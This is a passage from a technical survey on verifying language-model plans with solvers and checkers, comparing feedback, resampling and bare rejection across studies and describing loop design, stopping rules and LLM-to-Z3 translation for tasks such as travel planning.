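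| o4-mini | 89.2 | 74.3 | 85.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89.9 | 81.4 | 83.8 |

LORIS had the highest success rate with every model except GPT-4o-mini, the weakest. But the three systems differ in more than their feedback. The other two, for instance, use symbolic methods to assemble an invariant from pieces the model supplies. Li and colleagues also didn't test resampling or bare rejection. They count 140 programs as solvable by GPT-4.1 only through feedback because the first attempt failed in all five runs, but more attempts without feedback might have succeeded.

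The feedback can be wrong. When the researchers checked 108 translated proof steps by hand, 90 were correct, so about one in six could have led to a false complaint or hidden a real error. The method also has trouble when the fault isn't in any single step. In one program, the proof depends on noticing that a branch can never run. GPT-4.1's proof treated the branch as reachable, and after each round of feedback the model kept adjusting the details of that case.

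### Error messages for failed proofs

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6-sol write certificates for 105 dynamical systems, such as models of moving machines. A certificate is a formula whose properties guarantee that the system is stable or never enters an unsafe state. An SMT solver tries to prove that the formula has these properties. If it can't, the language model writes a proof in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. Failures go back to the language model, which can propose up to five certificates.

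The full method verified 81 of the 105 systems, compared with 63 for a single proposal without feedback. Cao and colleagues obtained the 63 by counting the full method's successes that had needed no feedback. The other 18 had both feedback and extra attempts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of feedback. That would require a condition with extra attempts but no feedback. A version with feedback but only SMT solvers verified 57 systems, fewer than the single proposal, which could use both the solvers and Lean.

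Cao and colleagues ran a better-controlled test on the Lean proofs alone. They took 26 statements whose first proof had failed and restarted each one from the same failed proof under three kinds of feedback, with 900 seconds for each statement.

| Feedback | Statements proved | Average time | Recorded tokens per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 of 26 | 874 s | 28,000 |
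| Lean's raw error messages | 17 of 26 | 491 s | 22,000 |
| Classified errors, their location, the remaining goal and matching library entries | 21 of 26 | 407 s | 27,000 |

Here a bare rejection was almost useless, even though it used as many tokens as the detailed feedback. (The token counts cover only 56% to 68% of the calls.) One of the system's proofs suggests why. The model's argument was sound, but it cited a fact about cosines without the "Real" prefix that Lean's library requires, and Lean's error message pointed to the name. A model told only that the proof had failed might have abandoned a sound argument.

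The 26 statements came from systems where the full version, with its detailed feedback, had already repaired at least one proof. This selection favours detailed feedback and could explain the difference between 17 and 21, but hardly the difference between 1 and 17. The bare-rejection condition also continued from a failed proof, so it doesn't show how well fresh attempts would have done.

### Chosen and random examples

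A regular expression is a pattern that describes a set of strings. For example, a(b|c)* matches an a followed by any sequence of b's and c's. In *Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents*, Liu, Sala and colleagues (2026) had models infer such patterns from strings labelled as matching or not matching. In the baseline condition, the model got growing numbers of random strings. In the other conditions, a program compared the model's pattern with the correct one and returned strings on which they disagreed. The most elaborate condition also had the model reflect on its errors and repair any pattern that didn't fit the examples seen so far.

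The next table gives success rates for GPT-OSS-120B at three levels of difficulty, measured by how deeply the repetitions are nested.

| Nested repetitions | Random strings | Counterexamples | Counterexamples, reflection and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| 3 | 27.0% | 61.9% | 77.8% |
| 4 | 3.2% | 23.8% | 38.1% |

In a second set of patterns with a richer syntax, success at the hardest level rose from 38.9% with random strings to 74.1% with the full method. Since random strings also gave the model new information, the comparison shows the value of choosing examples that expose the current mistake. Counterexamples without reflection and repair also used fewer tokens than random strings at most levels above the easiest, but the full method used more.

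The form of the counterexamples also mattered. Liu and colleagues grouped strings that revealed the same mistake, so that S[0-9]#run stood for ten separate strings. Of the patterns with three nested repetitions, the full method succeeded on 76.2% with grouped counterexamples and 52.4% with individual ones. The groups showed the model which differences between the strings didn't matter.

More guesses didn't have the same effect. In one variant, the model proposed ten patterns per round and the system kept the one that best fitted the examples. This variant solved 61.9% of patterns with two nested repetitions, compared with 71.4% for the simple counterexample loop, and did no better at the other two levels tested. With 21 patterns per level, the difference is only two patterns, but more guesses didn't appear to help. Both versions received counterexamples, so this comparison doesn't test resampling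 alone.

### When detailed feedback helps

If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, k attempts succeed with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

GPT-4 solved 40% of the Blocksworld problems with one answer. If it had had a 40% chance of solving each problem, 15 resamples would have solved 99.95% of them. They solved 68%, because the chance varied widely between problems and was close to zero for many. Resampling works when the model has a fair chance of solving a problem but happened to fail. Feedback has to change that chance, so it can help most on problems where the same prompt would keep failing.

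The content of the feedback is more likely to matter when the answer space is large and few answers are correct. Few guesses at a deeply nested pattern or a formal proof are correct, and a bare rejection rules out only one guess. Bare rejection is much more effective in a small space. As Stechly and colleagues point out, a model can solve any multiple-choice question by not repeating rejected answers. Detailed feedback also works in a small space, but a counterexample may leave the model with nothing to work out.

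It also matters whether the model can fix an error without disturbing the rest of its answer. Feedback worked well when one message identified one such error, as with a missing bound on j or a misspelled name in a proof. In the Game of 24, by contrast, learning that an expression equals 12 reveals little about which expression equals 24. In graph colouring, changing one point's colour to fix a clash can create a clash with another neighbour. A plan's first failing step is usually a local fault, but fixing it can cause problems later in the plan.

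Feedback should help most when the model can't yet solve the problem alone but can understand what went wrong. A weaker model may not understand the feedback, which could explain why GPT-4 gained nothing in Mystery Blocksworld and GPT-4o-mini did slightly worse with LORIS than with Clause2Inv. A very strong model makes fewer mistakes that need correcting, so it has less to gain. On patterns with three nested repetitions, the full method raised GPT-OSS-120B from 19.0% to 76.2% in a single run per pattern, while GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting went from 75.0% to 85.7%.

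For plans, a sensible starting point is to report the first failing step and its unmet precondition. This message is short, the Blocksworld results support it, and reporting all errors instead of only the first brought no further gain in any domain. A builder can then test whether a longer counterexample works better with the model in use.

### What a fair comparison needs

Equal numbers of attempts don't mean equal costs. Suppose the problem takes up p tokens of the prompt, and each failed attempt with its feedback adds another a. If the prompt keeps the whole history, k rounds require the model to read

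kp + a · k(k − 1)/2

tokens, while k resamples require only kp. If a equals p, 15 rounds of feedback use as much input as 120 resamples. The 15 resamples in the GPT-4 experiment were therefore a weak opponent for 15 rounds of feedback, and so perhaps were the 25. The difference shrinks when most of the cost lies in the model's output, as it often does with reasoning models. A fair test gives each method the same total number of input and output tokens, including those spent on problems it fails to solve.

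| Study | Bare rejection tested | Resampling tested | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stechly and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Equal attempts, and a test with 25 resamples |
| Hall and Eiers | Yes | Only at temperature 0 | Equal attempts |
| Pirzada and colleagues | No | Approximately | Equal time limit |
| Li and colleagues | No | No | Equal limits on time and tokens |
| Cao and colleagues, Lean proofs | Yes | No | Equal time limit, similar recorded tokens |
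| Liu and colleagues | No | No | Unequal, with token use reported |

None of the 2026 studies combines a proper resampling condition with equal token budgets, and none tests sequences of actions. The GPT-4 experiment is the only one here that compares feedback with resampling on plans, and GPT-4 is now far behind current models. A better experiment would start from plans that a current model got wrong and compare resampling, bare rejection, the first error and a full counterexample on the same failures. It would let the answers vary in every condition and repeat each run several times. It would score the results with a specification that the feedback program doesn't use. It would also include a simple program that copies values from the counterexample, to show how much of the repair requires a language model.

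## Running the loop and deciding when to stop

A checker and a way to phrase its feedback are enough for one round. Most hard requests need several rounds, so a builder also has to decide which earlier attempts to show the model, what to do when it repeats one, and when to give up.

### The procedure

The program below keeps two lists. `record` holds every plan that did not pass, with the message sent back to the model, and the program never deletes anything from it. `history` holds the attempts that appear in the prompt, and it can be much shorter.

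```
record  = []      # everything the checker has not accepted
history = []      # the attempts shown to the model
repeats = 0

for round in 1 .. MAX_ROUNDS:
    if time or tokens have run out: break

    answer = model(request, rules, history)
    plan   = parse(answer)

    if plan is unreadable:
        history.add(answer, "format error")
    else if plan matches an entry in record:
        repeats = repeats + 1
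        history.add(plan, the message stored with that entry)
    else:
        verdict, message, prefix = check(specification, plan)
        if verdict is "valid": return plan
        record.add(prefix if there is one, otherwise plan, message)
        history.add(plan, message)

    keep only the last HISTORY_LENGTH entries of history

    if repeats == MAX_REPEATS:
        history = []              # fresh prompt; record stays
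        repeats = 0

return fallback(specification)
```

A new plan matches an entry if it is the same plan or starts with a recorded prefix. After the twelve-step blocks plan fails at step 5, `record` contains its first five steps, and the program can skip the solver and reject any later plan that starts with them. It should compare the parsed actions, because different numbering or spacing could hide a repeat. A prefix belongs in `record` only if it contains an impossible step. When every step works but the plan misses the goal, a longer plan with the same beginning might succeed, so the program records the plan for exact matches only. If the solver returns "unknown", the program should ask for a different plan without describing this one as wrong.

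For short plans, the comparison saves almost no time because a validator is about as fast. The comparison is mainly useful for detecting that the model is stuck.

Designs differ in how much history they keep. Stechly and colleagues included all earlier attempts in each prompt in their GPT-4 experiment, and Liu and colleagues kept every counterexample. In *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures*, Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) normally included only the latest attempt, but also tested longer histories. In that test, GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, looked for meeting times that suited several people's calendars, with up to 50 rounds per problem. Accuracy rose as the prompt included more failed plans, but only marginally beyond ten. Including the criticism of those earlier plans made no significant difference.

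Listing each failed plan only once gave consistently worse results than keeping the repeats. The likely reason is that the model ran at temperature 0, where the same prompt usually produces the same answer. If the model repeats a plan and the program leaves out the duplicate, the next prompt is identical to the last one and the loop makes no progress. The pseudocode therefore adds repeats to the history.

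Restarting with a cleared history removes the model's earlier mistakes from the prompt. But it also restores the original prompt, and at temperature 0 the model will probably give the original answer again. A restart therefore needs some randomness in the output or a change in the prompt's wording.

If the specification is complete, a conventional planner can take over as the fallback, and the same checker should test the planner's output. *Verifiable LLM-Guided Focal SMT Solving for Quantified Arrays* (Lv, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a fallback of this kind. A language model suggests hints to an SMT solver on difficult formulas, and if ten rounds don't settle a formula, the solver continues alone for the remaining time. Z3 took an average of 0.8 seconds on the formulas it could solve without hints, while the time limit was 1,200 seconds. Where the unaided solver is that quick, it makes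 sense to also try it before the first call to the model.

If no planner applies, the fallback is to report failure, ideally with the most nearly valid plan and its remaining fault.

### Why classical CEGIS ends

CEGIS ends because each new candidate has to fit every counterexample found so far. *Decision Tree Learning in CEGIS-Based Termination Analysis* (2021) includes this requirement in its definition of a candidate, and its checker adds an example after each failure so that the same counterexample can't recur.

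Suppose there are N candidates. When one fails, the checker supplies an input on which it is wrong. Once that input is on the list of counterexamples, the candidate no longer fits the list, so the proposer can't propose it again. Every failed round therefore removes at least one candidate, and after at most N failed rounds the loop has either found a correct candidate or run out. If it has run out, none of the candidates is correct, because each was wrong on some input.

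The proof needs a finite number of candidates and a proposer that respects every counterexample on the list. The six-block domain has 72¹² twelve-step action sequences, so it meets the first condition. A language model doesn't meet the second, since nothing forces its next plan to respect the counterexamples in its prompt. Lv and colleagues found that in later rounds, 59.5% of the constraints their model suggested and 65.1% of the values it suggested for variables had appeared before, even though the prompt listed its earlier suggestions. Some of these repeats may have been useful in new combinations, but a repeated plan fails in the same way every time.

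Cutting the history short weakens the argument further. *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014) and *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (2015) analyse CEGIS proposers with too little memory to store every counterexample. A prompt that shows only the last ten failures has a similar limit. Even a model that always avoids the failures in its prompt could cycle through eleven wrong plans forever, because each plan would have dropped out of the prompt before the model proposed it again.

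A builder could restore the proof, for example by preventing the model from generating any sequence of actions that `record` rules out. But the proof would then guarantee only that the loop ends within about 2 × 10²² rounds, a limit too large to be useful.

A milder form of enforcement does help. Gundawar and colleagues tested it on Travel Planner, a set of requests for itineraries that meet a budget and other conditions. If the model picked a Los Angeles flat with a seven-night minimum stay for a five-night visit, the program deleted that flat from the data in all later prompts. With GPT-4o, the share of requests solved rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. With GPT-4o-mini it rose only from 12.2% to 12.7%, which is within the variation between runs. As in CEGIS, a failure reduces the options the proposer can choose from. Deleting an option is safe only if it can't appear in any valid plan. If the traveller's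 dates were flexible, for example, a valid plan could still include the flat with a seven-night stay.

### The 4/δ result

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, replace the lost proof with a probabilistic one. They model a loop that writes and verifies software in four stages: generating code, compiling it, finding loop invariants and completing the proof with an SMT solver. Each attempt at a stage succeeds with probability δ, and the loop repeats each stage until it succeeds before moving on to the next.

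The average number of attempts at one stage is 1/δ, so the average for all four is

E[attempts] = 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ + 1/δ = 4/δ

The process finishes with probability 1 as long as δ is above zero. With δ = 0.5, verification takes eight attempts on average. A planning loop with a single propose-and-check stage would need 1/δ attempts on average.

The figure 4/δ is the average number of attempts, not an upper limit as the paper's title suggests. With δ = 0.5, a timeout at 4/δ, or eight attempts, would abandon about 36% of runs. The paper also gives this average as 4/δ − 3, which can't be right, because at δ = 1 that equals one attempt, and four stages need at least four. Its separate bound on long runs is too low. At δ = 0.5, it implies that at most 0.01% of runs need more than 16 attempts, but the correct figure under the model is 1.1%.

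Dantas and colleagues support the result with 90,000 simulated trials, 10,000 for each of nine values of δ. Each trial added up four random numbers drawn from the distribution that the theorem assumes, without running a language model or verifier. All 90,000 trials took about 0.1 seconds in total. For δ = 0.1, they averaged 39.9 attempts against a predicted 40. This confirms the addition, but such trials cannot show whether a real loop behaves like the mathematical model. The paper leaves tests with real language models to future work, although its abstract presents the trials as evidence about how such systems behave.

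The result depends on the assumption that a failure never sends the process back to an earlier stage, although a change that completes a proof can easily break the code. It also depends on the assumption that earlier attempts don't affect later ones. This excludes models that get stuck, but it also excludes models that learn from feedback, which is the reason for using a loop.

The most problematic assumption is that δ is fixed and above zero. Dantas and colleagues list typical values such as 0.479 for Baldur, a system that writes formal proofs, but that figure is the share of a set of theorems that Baldur proved at the first attempt. In the formula, δ must be the chance of success on the problem at hand, which may be zero for some of the theorems Baldur missed.

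### Testing a constant success rate

The resampling results for GPT-4 show how much this difference matters. For all four tasks, the table compares the percentages that Stechly and colleagues observed with those given by the formula for a constant success rate, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

| Task | One try | 15 tries, predicted | 15 tries, observed | 25 tries, predicted | 25 tries, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
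| Blocksworld | 40 | 99.95 | 68 | over 99.9 | 72 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 93 | 40 | 99 | 44 |
| Game of 24 | 5 | 54 | 28 | 72 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 46 | 9 | 64 | 14 |

The prediction is far too high in every row. For the Game of 24, the researchers also went up to 150 tries and reached 70%, but a constant rate predicts 99.95%.

The obvious explanation is that the problems differ in difficulty. Suppose that GPT-4 always solved 35 of the 100 Blocksworld problems, had a 13% chance per try on another 38, and had no chance on the remaining 27. On average, it would then solve about 40 problems with one try, 68 with 15 and 72 with 25, which matches the observed results. Other splits would also fit, so these numbers are only an illustration. For the 27 problems it could never solve, δ would be zero and the expected number of attempts would be infinite.

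Researchers have found the same pattern with much larger numbers of samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports that the share of problems solved follows a smooth curve, related to a power law, for most of the models and tasks it covers. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains the slow growth. On each problem, the chance of still having no solution shrinks exponentially, as in the constant-rate formula. The average of that chance over all problems shrinks much more slowly, because a few problems with tiny success rates account for most of what remains. Llama 3 8B had no such group of very hard problems and didn't show the power law.

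A low sampling temperature pushes the success rate on each problem towards 0 or 1, because the model keeps giving the same answer. Part of the spread between problems may therefore come from the temperature, and GPT-4 might have gained more from 15 tries at a higher temperature.

### Results from loops with feedback

Jha and colleagues, whose six-block example the earlier sections use, tested their loop in 2023 on random blocks problems, 20 for each size from three to six blocks. Without the loop, GPT-4 solved 19 of 20 problems with three blocks but only 2 of 20 at the largest size. (The paper's text gives that size as ten blocks, which doesn't match the sizes tested.) They then charted how many rounds GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo needed with the solver's feedback.

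The experiments had no resampling baseline, so we can't tell from the number of rounds whether the counterexamples helped. A model with a 10% chance of producing a correct plan on each try would need ten rounds on average even if it ignored the feedback.

The first tests of LLM-Modulo, the framework with a bank of critics, came a year later. In *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework*, Gundawar, Verma and colleagues (2024) used 180 Travel Planner requests and allowed ten rounds. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate rose from 4.4% to 20.6%, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 0% to 5%. The loop usually fixed format errors within the first few rounds. Budget and accommodation errors lasted longer, probably because changing a hotel also changes the cost of the trip.

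The larger study by Valmeekam's team added three more tasks. Trip Planning requires a route through several cities using direct flights, Meeting Planning requires a schedule for seeing as many friends as possible in a day, and Calendar Scheduling requires a meeting time when everyone is free. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one answer and after up to ten rounds.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
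|---|---|---|---|
| Travel Planner | 2.8 → 15.0 | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Trip Planning | 6.2 → 12.1 | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
| Meeting Planning | 32.8 → 51.9 | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Calendar Scheduling | 36.9 → 61.6 | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The loop helped in all twelve cases, but the models still solved few of the hard problems. On the 200 trips with ten cities, GPT-4o went from 0 to 6 solved and Claude from 8 to 15. On Trip Planning as a whole, GPT-4o rose from 3.4% to 40%, but that gain may include many repaired format errors, since the weaker GPT-4o-mini did better than GPT-4o on the first answer.

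These experiments also lacked a resampling baseline, although one test compared kinds of feedback. On the calendar task, GPT-4o-mini did consistently worse with a bare rejection than with full feedback, but the first criticism alone worked about as well as the complete list. Asking for several candidates in each round had a larger effect. It raised the success rate after ten rounds from 61.6% to 87.4%, but required generating and checking many more candidates.

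Gundawar and colleagues' guarantee that every plan the system returns is correct covers only what the critics check. The critic they describe for Meeting Planning checks for clashes of time and place, so it would accept a day with fewer meetings than possible, even though the task is to meet as many friends as possible.

The models in these tests are now far behind the best ones. In the Soteria tests, nearly all of GPT-5.4-mini's plans passed within eight retries with the help of ready-made sub-plans. This suggests that current models need fewer rounds, although the tasks were different.

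Lv and colleagues give the clearest recent figures by round, though for formulas rather than plans. Z3 alone solved 13.9% of 1,015 formulas. With hints from the language model DeepSeek-V3.2, it solved 50.1% after one round and 69.1% after ten. Most of the gain came within three rounds. The same loop with random hints solved 43.0%, so about half of the improvement over plain Z3 needed no language model.

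### Choosing the budget

Limits of 10 or 15 rounds are common but don't come from a measured optimum. Gundawar and colleagues chose 10 because of cost. A limit on rounds alone can also mislead because rounds differ so much in length, whereas a limit on time or tokens treats ordinary and reasoning models alike. When Lv and colleagues switched DeepSeek to its reasoning mode, its answers averaged 8,439 tokens, and the 1,200-second limit left time for at most two rounds. The reasoning mode solved more formulas in the first round than the ordinary mode, but fewer in total.

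The loop can also stop early when there is no usable feedback for another round. *VeruSteer* (2026), a system that repairs programs for the Verus verifier, ends a run if it can't extract an error type from the verifier's output, even if rounds remain.

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?*, derive a stopping rule for loops whose checker makes mistakes. Let b be the probability that the current plan is valid, α the chance that a repair fixes an invalid plan, and β the chance that it damages a valid one. Another round changes the probability of having a valid plan by

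G = (1 − b)α − bβ

The loop should continue only while G is positive, that is, while b is below α/(α + β). With α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.75. If the system assigns its plan an 80% probability of being correct (b = 0.8), another repair would on average make the plan worse.

With an unreliable checker, repair can damage valid answers, and in some of the runs that Wu and colleagues measured, it damaged almost 94% of them. In a stress test on school mathematics problems, their stopping rule raised the share of valid answers by 60.6 percentage points compared with always repairing for five rounds, and it used only 0.72 rounds on average.

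If the validator classifies both valid and invalid plans correctly, b is 1 after an acceptance and 0 after a rejection. The loop should stop at the first accepted plan so that no later repair can damage it. After a rejection, G equals α, so if another round has any chance of success, the only reason to stop is the resources it would use.

That chance falls with every failure, because the problems still unsolved are increasingly the hard ones. In the illustrative split of the Blocksworld problems, the first try succeeds 40% of the time, but the next try has a 7% chance after one failure and about a 2% chance after 15. A builder can estimate the same figures from logged runs by finding the share of requests reaching each round that were solved in that round. The budget should end when that share is too small to justify another round.

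### Unsolvable problems and hard ones

A run that uses up its budget shows only that the plans it tried were wrong. The six-block problem has a ten-step solution, which puts b2 and then b4 on the table, moves b1 onto b2 and b6 onto b4, and finally moves b5 onto b3. Each of these five moves takes two actions, and no shorter plan exists because every block except b3 has to move. The problem is therefore solvable if the user allows ten steps but not if the user allows nine. A model could produce the same 15 rejected plans under either limit, so the log wouldn't show whether the problem was solvable.

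In the GPT-4 experiment, every graph had a valid colouring with the permitted number of colours, but GPT-4 failed to find one for 56 of the 100 graphs in 25 tries each. A system that treated 25 failures as proof that no solution exists would have been wrong about those 56 graphs.

CEGIS can prove that no plan exists by running out of candidates. To prove this in the loop with a language model, `record` would have to cover all 72⁹ (about 5 × 10¹⁶) sequences of nine actions. Each recorded prefix covers many sequences, but nothing makes the model propose plans in an order that covers all of them. The proof has to come from a solver that does its own search for a plan.

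The model may also claim that the task is impossible. No checker has tested that claim, so the program should call the fallback rather than accept the claim as a result. Persistent failure can also come from a faulty specification. For example, under the pick-up rule that Jha and colleagues printed, every plan that picks up a block from the table would fail. If even simple requests exhaust their budget, the builder should test the specification on a plan known to work before blaming the model. Without a proof that the task is impossible, the system should tell the user only that it found no valid plan within its budget.

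## Using the model as translator and letting the solver find the plan

A solver can search for a plan as well as check one. In this design, the language model only translates the request into constraints, and the solver looks for a plan that satisfies all of them. If the solver returns unsat, it has proved that no such plan exists, which rejecting a series of proposed plans can't do. However, the translation has to be complete before the search starts, because the solver can return any plan the constraints allow, even an absurd one.

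### A trip with two flights and two hotels

Suppose a traveller wants two nights away with a direct flight and a central hotel, for at most $500. The database has four options, and each gets a variable that is 1 if the traveller books it and 0 otherwise.

| Option | Variable | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Direct flight | f₁ | $320 |
| Flight with a stop | f₂ | $180 |
| Central hotel, two nights | h₁ | $300 |
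| Suburban hotel, two nights | h₂ | $180 |

The request then becomes four labelled constraints:

Trip: f₁ + f₂ = 1 and h₁ + h₂ = 1

Budget: 320f₁ + 180f₂ + 300h₁ + 180h₂ ≤ 500

Direct: f₁ = 1

Central: h₁ = 1

The solver returns unsat, because the direct flight and the central hotel together cost $620. The traveller can't change the fact that a trip needs one flight and one hotel, so the useful part of the core is Budget, Direct and Central. Relaxing any one of these makes the trip possible, and the system can offer the traveller all three choices:

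| Constraint to relax | Resulting trip | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | Direct flight, central hotel | $620 |
| Direct | Flight with a stop, central hotel | $480 |
| Central | Direct flight, suburban hotel | $500 |

The solver can also calculate how much a limit has to change. If it minimizes the cost while keeping Direct and Central, it finds $620, so the system can report the exact budget needed instead of relying on the model's estimate.

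With a budget of $450, the request has two conflicts. A trip with a direct flight costs at least $500 with either hotel, and a trip with a central hotel costs at least $480 with either flight. A solver normally returns one core at a time. If it returns Budget and Direct, and the traveller gives up the direct flight, the next search fails on Budget and Central. The system can avoid asking the traveller twice by computing the minimal correction sets first. Here the traveller must either raise the budget or give up both the direct flight and the central hotel.

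### Travel planning with generated solver code

*Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (Hao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applies this design to Travel Planner, the benchmark of itinerary requests on which the LLM-Modulo loop reached about 20% with GPT-4 Turbo. The benchmark's database lists 3.8 million flights, 9,552 restaurants and 5,064 places to stay.

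The language model first follows three worked examples in the prompt to write steps in English under nine headings, from destination cities to budget. It then turns the steps under each heading into Python code that looks up flights, restaurants and hotels in the database and passes the constraints to Z3. For a five-day trip to two cities, the steps put the first of three journeys on day 0, the last on day 4 and the other in between. In the code, this is t₀ = 0, t₂ = 4 and t₀ < t₁ < t₂. Z3 then picks the days, cities, flights, meals and hotels.

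The next table gives the percentage of requests for which each method produced a plan that met every requirement.

| Method | 180 validation requests | 1,000 test requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans directly | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| o1-preview plans directly | 10.0 | not tested |
| Mistral Large translates | 66.7 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4 translates | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus translates | 93.3 | 93.9 |

GPT-4 reached 97.0% on the test set with an extra stage that first puts the request into a fixed list of fields. Mistral Large did worse because it translated requests less accurately. Its most common mistake concerned travellers who would accept any room except a shared one. The constraint should have excluded shared rooms, but the model's code searched for a room type called "not shared room", which doesn't exist.

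Hao and colleagues write that their method is guaranteed to find a plan if one exists. That holds only if the translation is right and the solver finishes in time. Z3 exceeded its 30-minute limit on 1.3% of the requests.

The comparison with direct planning is also uneven, because the worked examples in the prompt spell out rules that the benchmark treats as common sense, such as not eating at the same restaurant twice and not taking one's own car on a trip that includes a flight. The translating model was therefore given most of the rules. In *ATLAS*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2025) object that this approach assumes all constraints are known in advance. Their system uses no solver, and its language models identify the constraints while searching for information. It solved 44.4% of the Travel Planner requests, compared with 23.3% for the best alternative they tested.

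By 2026, a high score on this benchmark no longer required a solver. *Decoupled Travel Planning with Behavior Forest* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to plan transport, meals, sights and accommodation separately. A program then checks the combined plan against shared limits such as the budget and records combinations that failed. With models no newer than DeepSeek-V3, the system solved 91.7% of the validation requests when it had to look up the data itself and 94.4% when the data came with the request.

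In a rerun, the method of Hao's team solved 85.0% of the 180 requests. It produced no plan for 18 of them, and nine of the plans it did produce broke a requirement the user had stated. Z3 had accepted all nine, so the fault must lie in the constraints or in the data the code passed to the solver.

### Requests that can't be met

When Z3 returns unsat, the core lists labels from the generated code, such as "valid flight index for flight 0". The language model reads the core, looks up more information and suggests a change. In one example, the core pointed to the first flight. The model found that no flight went from St. Petersburg to Rockford that day, searched for cities the traveller could reach, and suggested one. If the user agrees, the model edits the code and Z3 runs again. Otherwise, the model has to suggest something else.

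The printed code builds a separate Z3 problem for each ordered choice of destination cities. An unsat result rules out only that choice, so the system must get unsat for every choice to prove that no trip exists.

Hao and colleagues tested these repairs on 39 impossible requests for international trips at Christmas and on 12 Travel Planner requests that they had made impossible. One simulated user agreed to every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the destination. The table shows how often the system reached a feasible plan, averaged over the users.

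| Version | Christmas trips | Travel Planner requests |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, up to 10 rounds | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Without the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Users answer only "agree" or "disagree" | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| Without the solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

The version without a solver had only one round because it had no way to detect a failed suggestion, so much of that gap may come from the other version's extra attempts. The comparison with and without the unsatisfiable core is fairer because both versions had ten rounds. The core added 15 percentage points on the Christmas trips and five points, or only three of 60 runs, on the other set.

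Users who refused to raise the budget were the hardest to satisfy, with 59.0% success on the Christmas trips, compared with 89.7% for the user who agreed to everything. Like the $450 trip, 27 of the 39 Christmas requests were impossible for more than one reason, so a single change was often not enough. The success rate doesn't show whether the system found a small change, because a suggestion to raise the budget to $5,000 counts as a success even if $620 would have been enough.

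### A translator for many kinds of problem

The travel system depended on examples about travel. Its successor, LLMFP, which Hao, Zhang and Fan (2024) describe in *Planning Anything with Rigor*, uses the same prompts for every domain. It treats planning as constrained optimization:

minimize f(x) subject to g(x) ≤ 0 and h(x) = 0

Here x stands for the decisions, f for the cost, and g and h for the constraints. In one task a company buys coffee beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two sites and ships the coffee to three cafés. The decisions x are the amounts to buy, roast and ship, and f is the total cost.

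LLMFP works in five stages. First, the model names the goal, the decisions and the constraints, including constraints that are only implied in the description. Next it lists every variable with its type and role, and then it writes the Z3 code. After the code runs, the model puts the result into a standard format and comments on whether it makes sense. Finally, the model rates its work in the earlier stages, rewrites any stage it thinks is wrong and continues from there, up to five times. For problems with explicit actions, such as Blocksworld, LLMFP skips the first stage because the description already includes all preconditions and effects.

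Hao and colleagues tested LLMFP on nine tasks. Five require choosing quantities or assignments under many constraints: the coffee company, staff rotas, plant closures, sharing tasks among robots, and warehouse routes. The other four require sequences of actions: Blocksworld, Mystery Blocksworld, preparing to watch a film, and robots carrying balls between rooms. The table gives the average percentage of problems for which each method found the best possible plan.

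| Method | Five constraint tasks | Four action tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o plans directly | 0.7 | 32.0 |
| o1-preview plans directly | 29.7 | 68.1 |
| GPT-4o writes Z3 code in one go | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet writes Z3 code in one go | 62.4 | 0.0 |
| LLMFP with GPT-4o | 79.1 | 87.5 |
| LLMFP with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.7 | 91.8 |

The paper gives overall averages of 83.7% for GPT-4o and 86.8% for Claude, although its results for the nine tasks average 82.8% and 85.6%. The results for code written in one go show that access to Z3 wasn't enough for these models, which needed the intermediate stages to produce a usable translation.

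Translating helps on Mystery Blocksworld, where the disguised names had severely hurt GPT-4's planning. Even o1-preview found the best plan for only 31.9% of these problems. LLMFP with Claude found it for 98.0%, because a solver works the same way whether a variable is called "clear" or "province".

To separate translation from search, the researchers also gave o1-preview the coffee problem already formulated mathematically. Its success rate rose only from 25.9% to 34.2%, so most of its difficulty lay in finding the optimum. All these baselines are models from 2024, so the gaps in the table don't describe current models.

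### How a solver exploits a missing constraint

Some of LLMFP's failures were plans that no person would propose. In the coffee task, the model sometimes omitted the constraint that a site can't roast more beans than it receives. Z3 was minimizing cost, so it returned a plan that delivered the coffee without buying any beans. Without a rule that amounts can't be negative, a plan could also save money by shipping negative quantities.

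The same thing happened in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid. The code stated which squares were adjacent but not which weren't, so Z3 made distant squares adjacent to shorten the route. In an earlier test of the travel system on other tasks, the program had to pick ten different blocks with a high total score. In two of 25 cases, the code didn't require the blocks to be different, and the plan repeated the same high-scoring ones.

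The small trip shows why this happens easily. Suppose the translation says "not the suburban hotel" instead of "the central hotel" and omits the requirement that a trip include a hotel. The solver can then meet the $500 budget by taking the direct flight for $320 and booking no hotel. A language model that proposed trips would rarely suggest this, so a checker with the same gap might run for months without causing harm. But a solver can return any assignment that the constraints allow, and when it minimizes cost, it favours plans that skip whatever requirements the translation left out.

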